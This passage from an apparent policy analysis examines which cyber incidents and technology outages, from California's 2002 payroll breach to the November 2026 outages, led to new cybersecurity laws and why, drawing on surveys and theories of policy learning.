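Israel also shows how little such support may achieve. Hackers linked to Iran broke into the control systems of its civilian water supply in 2020. Yet years later, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler was still arguing in the *Times of Israel* for a proposed law requiring organisations to maintain a basic level of protection. She pointed out that comprehensive rules had existed in the European Union for nearly a decade.

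### After the Düsseldorf attack

The ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital in September 2020 let researchers study a real event that many people believed had killed a patient. Political scientists surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state, North Rhine-Westphalia, between 30 September and 6 October, about a week after press coverage peaked. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf. Despite headlines about a death, only 58 percent picked the cyberattack over invented stories such as a fire at the city library, and the rest had missed or forgotten it.

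The researchers then matched people who knew of the attack with similar people who didn't, which left 595 people. Those who knew of the attack were less confident that the German government could prevent future cyberattacks, scoring 0.2 points lower on a scale from 1 to 6, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.37. After conventional terrorism, by contrast, people often rally behind their government.

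The researchers explain the fall by two emotions that pull in opposite directions. Each extra point of anger went with 0.135 points more confidence, and each extra point of dread with 0.370 points less. They argue that confidence fell because dread has the stronger pull. But knowing of the attack went with a much larger rise in anger (0.493 points) than in dread (0.163 points), so the two effects almost cancel out:

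- through anger: 0.493 × 0.135 = +0.067
- through dread: 0.163 × −0.370 = −0.060

Something else must explain nearly all of the 0.2-point fall. People may have concluded that a government that failed to protect a hospital would fail again. People who follow the news may also have trusted the government less to begin with, and the matching may not have removed that difference.

People who knew more details of the attack felt less dread and lost less confidence. This fits Miguel Gomez and Christopher Whyte's 2021 argument that people come to treat cyber threats as normal when they live with a steady run of limited incidents. Getting used to the threat would make doom scenarios less frightening, but it could also make the next real incident easier to ignore. The Düsseldorf survey can't distinguish these two effects, because respondents were questioned only once and were not asked what new rules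 they wanted.

### From a news report to a law

The experiments assign reports at random, so differences in participants' answers can be attributed to the reports. The Düsseldorf comparison is weaker because people who knew of the attack also differed in age, gender and income from those who didn't. But every participant in the experiments watches the report and answers questions about it straight away. Real attacks have to compete with other news, and many never get the public's attention. Even when one does, people may have lost interest by the time a legislature votes.

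*Wargames as Data* (2023), which reviews ways of studying cyber conflict, lists further weaknesses of survey experiments. They are short, so participants may answer without weighing the drawbacks of their choices, and people tend to express their ideals instead of what they would really do. The experiments also leave out how other people would react to those choices. A participant can choose strict regulation without hearing how much it would cost, but opponents of a real proposal will tell voters.

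*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, cites experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared that refusing would hurt them politically. If a deadly cyberattack made people angry enough to want retaliation, their leaders would probably take that into account. Public demand for security standards would have less influence, because well-organised firms would oppose the standards.

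## Which cyber incidents changed the law, and which did not?

The survey experiments described terrorists killing train passengers by hacking a railway. Nobody has yet done this, but governments have passed several laws after cyber incidents that, as far as anyone knows, killed no one. Other incidents, some far larger, led to very little legal change.

### An afterthought in California

California passed the first breach notification law in the United States in 2002. Joseph Simitian, then a new member of the state Assembly, described its origins in a talk printed in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). He had planned a modest bill requiring websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two lawyers for advice. One suggested adding a duty to notify people when their data had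 been breached, though she called it a long shot. The other expected fierce resistance but thought the clause would at least be something to trade away. Simitian added it, and the bill passed the 80-member Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum required.

On 5 April 2002 hackers broke into a state data centre that held payroll records, including Social Security numbers, for 265,000 state employees. The centre noticed the breach on 7 May and told the employees on 21 May. All 120 members of the legislature were on the payroll and received the same form letter as the other employees. Steve Peace, a senior state senator, held a hearing in June, and he and Simitian then pushed identical notification bills through the two houses.

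Opposition almost disappeared. Simitian thought it helped that every legislator had just been a victim. It also helped that the bill covered state agencies, because some Republicans liked having the chance to criticize the bureaucracy. Businesses won concessions, including an exemption for encrypted data. Simitian's version passed its last vote on 31 August, unanimously and without debate. The governor approved Peace's version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), on 25 September, less than six months after the break-in. The privacy policy requirement, which the breach had not helped, became law a year later.

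Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, sees a change in how legislators understood the problem. Earlier laws concentrated on punishing hackers, while this one put a duty on the organisations that hackers broke into. In Peter May's terms, that is social learning. But the law doesn't fit the breach very well, because it required neither firewalls nor patches. The server stood outside the centre's firewall and lacked a patch that a state official admitted would have stopped the attack.

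The new law wouldn't have shortened the delay much either. Employees waited 46 days for their letters, but nobody knew about the break-in for the first 32. After that, a police task force told the centre to keep quiet during the investigation, and the law expressly allows such delays. Simitian also hoped that "shame and cost" would push organisations to improve their security. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, 2021) estimates that such laws cut identity theft from breaches by 5.7 percent on average.

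### ChoicePoint and the other states

California's law helped make the next incident visible. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that collected and sold personal data, had sold the details of about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California law on ID theft seen as model* (2005), ChoicePoint at first notified only the 35,000 victims in California, the only state that required notice. News coverage and protests from 38 state attorneys general then made it notify the rest. Swindlers had deceived ChoicePoint in a similar way a few years earlier, before the law took effect, and hardly anyone had heard about it.

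Georgia legislators introduced a notification bill within days. By May 2005 six states had passed laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005) describes how closely several followed California's. Georgia's law covered only data brokers like ChoicePoint, and Indiana's only state agencies. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 22 new state laws in 2005.

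All this followed a fairly small breach at ChoicePoint. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, raised the number of people affected to more than 163,000, attributed at least 800 cases of identity theft to the breach, and made ChoicePoint pay $15 million.

Congress could respond to the same incident and follow the same Californian model. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, counts almost twenty bills in the two years after ChoicePoint, none of which became a general notification law. Eight committees could claim jurisdiction, and in 2006 two House committees each replaced the text of the other's bill with their own. Business groups wanted one federal law to replace the states' differing rules, but consumer groups feared that a weak federal law would override strong state ones.

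In December 2006, Congress passed a narrow law on how the Department of Veterans Affairs should notify people of data breaches. Earlier that year, a burglar had stolen computer equipment holding the details of 26.5 million veterans from the home of a department employee. The FBI recovered the equipment before the law passed and found no sign that anyone had opened the files. The incident therefore changed the law even though it probably led to no identity theft.

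### The warnings of 2012

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 was an attempt to set security standards for critical infrastructure before a disaster. Palmer (2014), in *Critical Infrastructure*, describes the dispute over it. Supporters of mandatory standards thought voluntary efforts and market forces would not protect power grids and water supplies in time. Opponents, many of them in the industries concerned, thought the government understood too little about so many different sectors to regulate them well, and that mandates would be costly and discourage innovation.

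On 2 August 2012 the Cybersecurity Act got 52 votes in the Senate, eight short of the 60 it needed to end debate. In October the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The Senate tried again in November and the bill got 51 votes, so the warning had evidently not won over the senators whose support it needed. In February 2013 President Obama issued an executive order directing officials to draw up standards that companies could adopt voluntarily.

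### Clearance files and credit records

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' records, disclosed one of the most damaging thefts in the government's history. Hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken more than 21 million records from background checks for security clearances. The files included details about divorce, drug use and debt that a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. Winterton (2023), in *Identifying Conflicting Incentives in United States Federal Cybersecurity Policy*, blames the breach on outdated systems and "a fractured maze of government oversight".

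The director of the office resigned, and officials spent a month hurriedly tightening logins across the government. In December Congress passed a cybersecurity law. Its main part protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats, an idea that Congress had been considering for years and that would not have kept anyone out of the personnel files. A less noticed part addressed the breach much more directly. It required agencies to encrypt sensitive data and use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password). The breach therefore led to some instrumental learning, but only within the government.

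Equifax, one of three credit bureaus that keep credit records on most American adults, announced in September 2017 that hackers had broken in. They had stolen the details of about 147 million people through a software flaw that Equifax could have patched in March. The chief executive lost his job. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed automatically fining credit bureaus for each person whose data they lost, but Congress did not pass their bill. In May 2018 Congress passed a law that mainly loosened bank regulation but also made it free to freeze one's credit, which stops a thief from opening accounts in one's name.

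The Senate weakened consumers' position less than seven weeks after Equifax announced its breach, voting 51 to 50 to overturn a new rule that would have let people join together to sue banks and other financial companies. The campaign against the rule had begun before the breach, but the breach didn't stop it. Regulators and states later made Equifax pay at least $575 million under existing laws.

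### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used software from the Texas company SolarWinds. The American government blamed Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to spy on nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. Nothing stopped working, and most Americans would have noticed no difference.

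On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication, and told officials to write security requirements for software the government buys. The order also created a board to review major incidents. Biden didn't need a vote in Congress, because a president can direct federal agencies and shape the terms of their contracts. Much of the order has lasted. In January 2025 Biden issued a further order that would have made software suppliers submit proof of their security for checking, but President Trump dropped that requirement in June.

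Officials spent months drafting Biden's 2021 order because of SolarWinds. Five days before he signed it, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the line that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out. Because of the timing, the pipeline attack could be mistaken for the order's cause, but at most it gave officials a better moment to announce the order.

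The Colonial shutdown led the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to issue the first mandatory cybersecurity requirements for American pipelines twenty days later. TSA had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. Operators now had to report incidents within 12 hours and name a person whom officials could reach at any time. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware. TSA could move so quickly because an existing law let it issue security directives without the usual public consultation.

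Pipeline companies complained that the July directive was too rigid, and a year later TSA rewrote it to set goals and let the companies choose how to meet them. This revision is a reasonable example of instrumental learning, since the agency changed the tool after seeing how it worked. TSA kept renewing the directives and proposed a permanent rule in November 2024.

### A reporting law that still waits for its rule

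The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It requires companies that run essential services to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces CIRCIA to concerns after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline incidents, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it seem more urgent. Members of both parties had proposed reporting rules in 2021, but negotiators left them out of that December's defence bill. Congress passed them within three weeks of the invasion. Fear of an attack that had not happened may have determined when the law passed, although similar fears had not persuaded the Senate to act in 2012.

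The reporting duty takes effect only when CISA issues a detailed rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can do little more than encourage companies to report.

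Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. That may produce a better rule, since a company under attack shouldn't have to report the same information several times. It also gives organised firms a second chance to shape the policy after the public has stopped paying attention.

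### Optus and Medibank

Australia acted faster. On 22 September 2022 the telephone company Optus disclosed a breach that exposed up to 9.8 million current and former customers, in a country of about 26 million people. The next month hackers stole the records of 9.7 million people from Medibank, a health insurer. When Medibank refused to pay a ransom, the hackers published files on customers' abortions and addiction treatment. Phones and hospitals kept working, but publishing the files made the harm far more personal than in a normal leak.

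Less than three months after the Optus breach, Australia's Parliament raised the maximum penalty for serious privacy breaches from A$2.2 million to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, or 30 percent of the company's turnover over the relevant period. The previous government had already published a draft bill with a maximum of A$10 million or 10 percent of turnover. The larger figures came from a formula that Parliament had just adopted for competition and consumer law. The new maximum did not apply to the Optus and Medibank breaches, which happened before the change.

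The Cyber Security Act 2024 came 26 months after the Optus breach. Among other things, it requires businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours, sets up a board to review major incidents, and lets the government set security standards for smart devices such as internet-connected cameras. The device standards have no obvious connection with either breach. Like the American drug amendments of 1962, the act combined a response to a scandal with worthwhile rules that the scandal had not shown to be necessary.

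### Change Healthcare and Salt Typhoon

Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical bills for much of the United States, shut down its systems in February 2024 after a ransomware attack. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. The attackers also stole data on about 190 million people, the largest breach of health records in American history. As with the hurricanes in Birkland's research, the attack led mainly to relief, and the government advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals and doctors. Several senators proposed security standards for the health sector, but none of their bills passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. The main hospital association opposed mandatory requirements on hospitals, which it regarded as victims of crime. The health department proposed stricter rules of its own in December 2024 but had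 not finalized them a year later.

In autumn 2024 reports emerged that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. Officials eventually counted at least nine companies affected. The hackers reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, and they targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the presidential campaign. In December Congress provided about $3 billion for an existing, underfunded programme to remove Chinese-made equipment from rural networks, though the hackers had largely exploited flaws in other manufacturers' equipment.

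The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) addressed the problem more directly in January 2025, when it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required telephone companies to secure their networks. In November 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew the ruling, saying it had misread the law and pointing to the companies' voluntary improvements.

### Comparing the cases

The delays in the table run from the date the public learned of the incident, except in California, where the delay runs from the break-in.

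| Incident | Scale and victims | Visible disruption | Proposal ready | What followed | Delay | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California payroll, 2002 | 265,000 state employees, including all legislators | No | Yes | First state notification law | Under 6 months | Yes |
| ChoicePoint, 2005 | 163,000 consumers | No | Yes | Laws in 22 states, no general federal law | Within a year | Yes, and spread to every state |
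| Veterans Affairs, 2006 | 26.5 million veterans | No | Yes | Notification law for one department | 7 months | Yes |
| Official warnings, 2012 | None | No | Yes | Bill failed | – | – |
| Personnel office, 2015 | Over 21 million clearance records | No | Yes | Information sharing, security rules for agencies | 6 months | Lapsed for some weeks in 2025 |
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million consumers | No | Partly | Free credit freezes | 8 months | Yes |
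| SolarWinds, 2020 | 9 agencies, about 100 companies | No | Partly | Executive order | 5 months | Mostly |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | One company, drivers on the East Coast | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | Mandatory pipeline directives | 20 days | Yes, with revisions |
| SolarWinds and Colonial together | As above | Partly | Yes | CIRCIA | 15 and 10 months | Law stands, duty not yet in effect |
| Optus and Medibank, 2022 | 9.8 and 9.7 million customers | Little | Yes | Higher penalties, then Cyber Security Act | Under 3 and 26 months | Yes |
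| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About 190 million people, hospitals, pharmacies | Yes | Partly | Relief payments | – | – |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | At least 9 telephone companies, presidential campaign | No | Partly | FCC ruling | About 4 months | No, withdrawn in 10 months |

These cases are too few to settle which explanation is right, and all of them are famous, some because a law followed. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, counted 80 breaches in the eight months up to October 2005, but histories of the subject usually mention only ChoicePoint and a few others. Whether a proposal was "ready" is also a matter of judgement, and it is easy to call one ready too readily after learning that a law passed.

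Some simple factors, such as the number of victims, are poor predictors of which incidents changed the law. The Equifax breach exposed about 900 times as many people as the ChoicePoint breach, yet consumers gained little more than free credit freezes.

Visible disruption isn't necessary either, since California's law, the other states' laws and Biden's order all followed incidents that interrupted nothing. It also isn't enough, since the Change Healthcare attack disrupted medical payments for weeks and didn't lead quickly to binding rules. The pipeline attack did, though the pipeline was shut for less than a week. Empty filling stations may have been more visible to the public than unpaid hospital bills. The pipeline case suggests that visible disruption can speed up a response, but TSA's unusual legal power explains the 20-day response at least as well.

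Harm to powerful people explains California's law well. Regan gives an older example, the 1988 law protecting the privacy of video rentals, which Congress passed after a newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. But the stolen clearance files also included those of senior officials, and James Comey, then director of the FBI, assumed that the hackers had his. Salt Typhoon targeted a future president, and Equifax's files probably included most members of Congress. Having lawmakers among the victims may help a bill, but these cases suggest that it rarely overcomes other obstacles.

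Nearly every successful effort to change the law had a ready proposal, as Kingdon's theory predicts. But failed efforts had them too. One was ready in 2012, and Congress had many notification bills after 2005. A ready proposal therefore helps explain how a legislature can act within months, but not why one legislature acts and another doesn't.

ChoicePoint offers the best comparison because the incident and the model law were the same everywhere. Differences in salience or harm therefore can't explain why 22 state legislatures passed a law in 2005 and Congress did not. Congress had more committees competing for jurisdiction, and it had to decide what would happen to the states' laws. Australia's quick vote on penalties also fits this explanation, since its government controlled the lower house and could pass a bill in the upper house with the Greens and one other senator. But a simpler legislature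 doesn't guarantee a law, since more than half of the American states also failed to act in 2005.

Organised opposition accounts for several of the failures, especially that of the 2012 bill. It works less well as a general explanation, because the strength of opposition can depend on the incident. California's businesses had the same interests before and after the payroll breach, but they resisted much less once every legislator had received a letter. The content of a bill also mattered. The American statutes that passed mostly required organisations to notify victims, report incidents or share information. Security requirements for private companies did much worse in Congress, since they are more expensive and opponents can plausibly argue that the government will choose the wrong ones.

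Existing legal authority let TSA and the president avoid a legislative fight. Officials can act faster this way, but their successors can often reverse their actions without a vote, as the FCC's withdrawn ruling shows. By contrast, no state repealed its notification law.

### The stolen passwords behind the big incidents

Several of these incidents began with a stolen login. The hackers who took the clearance files used one from a contractor. Colonial's attackers got in through an account that nobody used any more, and investigators later found its password in a batch of leaked passwords. Medibank's attackers used a contractor's login, according to the privacy regulator's lawsuit, and Change Healthcare's used a stolen login for a remote-access system. Multi-factor authentication would have made all four intrusions much harder.

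Credential leaks can therefore influence the law indirectly, when someone uses a stolen password to cause an incident that people notice. But the rules that followed covered the organisation or industry where the incident happened. Federal agencies had to strengthen their logins after the personnel office breach, and pipeline operators had to do the same after the Colonial shutdown. Almost three years later, Change Healthcare still had a remote-access system that required only a password.

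## Do visible failures that cause no lasting damage move lawmakers?

Thieves, extortionists or spies caused most of the incidents that led to new cyber laws, and they harmed people even when nothing stopped working. Accidental outages are a better test of whether visibility alone moves lawmakers, because millions of people can notice an outage that does little lasting harm. The United States had several such outages in November 2026.

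### Six days in November

On 12 November, people in 74 countries lost access to Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), email was down for almost 24 hours, but no messages were lost.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the outage to a defect in a July update to the gateway servers that connect users to the email service. Under heavy load, the defect made processes wait for one another until a server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's tests missed it because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder.

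The defect had no effect for more than three months. Then traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, shifted to the same gateways while nearly 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. When a server froze, its traffic moved to the next one, and within two hours more than 80 percent were unresponsive. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) adds a third trigger, the daily peak in North American traffic, and describes the combination of the three conditions as normal for the service.

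The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but said the halt had not caused all of them. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, later blamed the outage for more than 18,000 cancellations affecting over 1.5 million passengers. Controllers landed 3,500 planes during the outage. CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* (2026) reported that the FAA expected the disruption to last only two more days.

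NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports testimony by the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, that a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre optic line he was connecting to had a fault. When the router did not configure properly, he forced the change through. This set off a flood of signals on an old copper backup line, which overwhelmed the network.

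ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the failures that followed. The table adds the first two.

| Date | Organisation | What people noticed | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | No email | Defect in a July update |
| 13 November | FAA | No departures nationwide | Router installation on an ageing network |
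| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed transactions, also at other large banks | "Software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Some delayed flights | Unspecified "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple | Trouble with payments, apps and storage | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Failed logins | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Slow internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

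Only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems. That would hardly have been national news in most weeks, but the failures of the previous days made it look like part of a pattern, as happened with the air crashes of 1978 and 1979.

### An attack, or too many patches?

Many people suspected a foreign attack. On 18 November three senior officials told the House Homeland Security Committee that they had found no evidence of one (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out an orchestrated attack by a foreign power. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was "98 percent confident" that no adversary was involved. Mullin had added to the confusion by saying on television that AI might have been responsible, citing conversations with unnamed technology executives.

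AI may have contributed less directly, by finding flaws that somebody then has to patch. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

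Most of the flaws in these figures were probably there already, and attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of those recorded, so the figures don't mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. Every patch changes a working system, so a company that installs all of them quickly risks more outages, mostly to fix flaws that no attacker would have used. If it waits, it may leave unfixed one of the few that attackers will exploit, and it often can't tell in advance which those are.

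The number of patches will probably keep growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a public list of flaws found with Anthropic's AI models. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

Clayton told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading faster because of advances in computing, and that people should expect some trouble as a result. He added that many networks combine equipment from different decades. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) likewise expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

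This is a plausible account of why outages might become more common, but it fits the November failures only loosely. The NSA's slowdown fits best. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that Clayton connected it with patches to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The FAA's contractor was replacing old equipment under a modernisation programme. Microsoft's defect came from an update that had been running for months, so a rush to patch in November can't explain it. JPMorgan's "software bug" is too vague a description to show whether patching was involved.

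Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, thought the discussion of flaws found by AI had become a distraction. He argued in Starks (2026), *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, that organisations should build systems that can withstand disruption, whether from an attack, a bad patch or a failed upgrade.

### The response in Washington

On the evening of the flight halt, Duffy called the situation an "emergency" and asked Congress for billions of dollars more to replace old equipment, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). The administration raised its request to $50 billion, from the $30 billion it had been seeking a few days earlier. At a House hearing on 1 December, Representative Jesús García asked Bedford why the request had grown by $20 billion in five days, and Bedford said the question was "above my pay grade".

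Lawmakers of both parties wanted an itemised account of the $50 billion. They also asked about the $12.5 billion Congress had approved in 2025, some of which the FAA had not yet spent. Representative Hank Johnson worried that in the rush to modernise "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress" (Mitchell, 2026, *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*). The outage had clearly got the attention of Congress, but it brought scrutiny of the administration's plan as well as support.

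The hearing on 18 November is weaker evidence of a response because it was the committee's annual session on worldwide threats, although the outages came to dominate it. At the hearing, Mullin announced a phone call with companies about warning their customers before large updates. He stressed that the government was "not pressuring the industry", and his main reason for the call was that unexplained outages frighten people.

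Advance notice would ease the fear and let customers prepare backups, but it would have done little about the two largest failures. Microsoft would have announced its update in July, nearly four months before anything broke, and the FAA's own contractor was installing the router.

The departure of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, is harder to interpret. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, attributes it to clashes with other officials over AI security. PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026) reports that President Trump replaced him "following a string of" outages, but does not give a reason. If Geller is right, Cairncross might have left in November even without the outages.

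New bills also appeared, including proposals for a board to investigate major incidents. But the current Congress had only weeks left, and bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats, who pressed Bedford hardest, were due to take control in January.

### The flight notices of 2023

A visible failure without lasting damage led to an aviation law in 2023. On 11 January, the FAA halted departures for about an hour and a half after contract workers accidentally deleted files in the system that sends pilots notices about hazards. Two weeks later, the House voted 424 to 4 for a bill to improve that system, and the bill became law in June.

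The House had passed an earlier version before the outage, so advocates had a proposal ready, as Kingdon would have expected. The bill had no organised opponents, since it required a government agency to set up a task force and imposed no costs on private companies. The outage's visibility seems to have been enough to get a cheap, uncontroversial bill passed. But the law dealt only with hazard notices and would not have stopped a technician in Arkansas from overloading a different part of the network.

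### CrowdStrike

The outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger than the one in 2023. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

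CrowdStrike published a detailed analysis the next month. Falcon regularly receives small files that describe new methods of attack. A new type of file defined 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files of this type accepted any value for the last piece, so the program never tried to read it, and tests passed. The file sent on 19 July required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing piece, read from the wrong part of the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

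CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but affected computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

In September a House subcommittee questioned Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, who apologised. Congress passed no law in response. Any useful rule would have regulated how private companies test or release their software, and such requirements had long tended to fail in Congress. Delta Air Lines, which estimated its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike.

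The engineering changes were more substantial. CrowdStrike added the missing check, began to release such files in stages, and gave customers more control over when to install them. Microsoft built tools to repair computers that can't start and began work on letting security programs run outside the core of Windows, where a crash does less damage. These changes addressed the causes of the failure, so they are good evidence of organisational learning. CrowdStrike also had strong commercial reasons to make its changes, since its customers could leave.

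Releasing updates in stages doesn't catch every defect, as Microsoft found in 2026. Its July update had already run worldwide without trouble, so a slower release would probably not have exposed the defect. Because the defect was months old, engineers couldn't simply reverse the latest change. They had to write a new update while waiting traffic kept knocking out the servers they restarted.

The CrowdStrike outage may also have hurt people. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied, but they did not measure whether patients died. As with ransomware, any extra deaths would be hard to see without comparing hospital records.

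### A backdoor in XZ Utils

Four months before the CrowdStrike outage, the world came close to a far more dangerous failure that few people outside the software industry heard about. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, pressed Collin to accept more help. Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers.

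On many Linux systems, the remote login program indirectly loaded part of XZ Utils. The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux, not the stable versions that most servers use.

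Engineers responded quickly. Linux distributors removed the affected versions, and the developers of the login program made it unnecessary to load the extra software through which the backdoor got in. Congress did nothing comparable. Senators had proposed a bill on the security of open-source software in 2022, after a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, but the XZ Utils backdoor did not win it enough support to pass. The backdoor could have done enormous harm, but it caused no outage and had no known victims.

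The XZ Utils backdoor could have been a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because it revealed that greater harm was possible. But that harm was probably too hypothetical to alarm anyone without technical knowledge.

### How near misses encourage risk

Some experiments suggest that people can treat a near miss as a success instead of a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or narrowly escaped failure because the spacecraft happened to be well placed relative to the sun. People rated the manager much more favourably after the lucky escape than after the failure, and almost as well as after the success.

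In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through bad weather. All knew the probability of damage. Those who also learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on.

Participants already knew the probability, and the earlier escapes did not change it. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the danger had come to feel smaller anyway. If the size of the danger had been unknown, the safe outcomes could have been a good reason to lower the estimate.

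The way people interpret a near miss matters too. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. It found that people took fewer precautions after an event that looked like a disaster that did not happen, but more after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened.

The flight halt can be read as a sign of resilience or of danger. Controllers landed 3,500 planes, which suggests that the system works well even when its network fails. But Bedford told Congress that a complete failure would have put lives at risk, and Duffy spoke of an emergency. Officials who want money have a reason to prefer the more alarming reading, but it may still be correct.

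The failed installation on 21 October may be a better example of the effect. Nothing serious happened that day, and three weeks later the technician came back and forced the router to work. Nobody has shown that the first attempt made him or his employer more confident, and he may not have known about the fault in the line. Legislators also differ from individuals who play a game or judge a story, because they can win attention by blaming someone else for a risk.

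### Learning or only attention?

Three weeks after the flight halt, some changes reflected an understanding of what had gone wrong. Scripps News' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) reports that the FAA stopped installing the same kind of router. Bedford promised to repair the weakness and supervise contractors more closely. The pause in installations is only a precaution, but it would be instrumental learning in May's sense if the FAA kept its promise and wrote closer supervision into its contracts.

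The request for $50 billion looks more like political learning. The administration wanted the money before the outage and raised the figure within days, while officials were still weighing user error, an installation problem or a faulty router as the cause. The network failed during an upgrade, so more money for upgrades would not by itself prevent a repeat, though replacing the copper lines may well be sensible.

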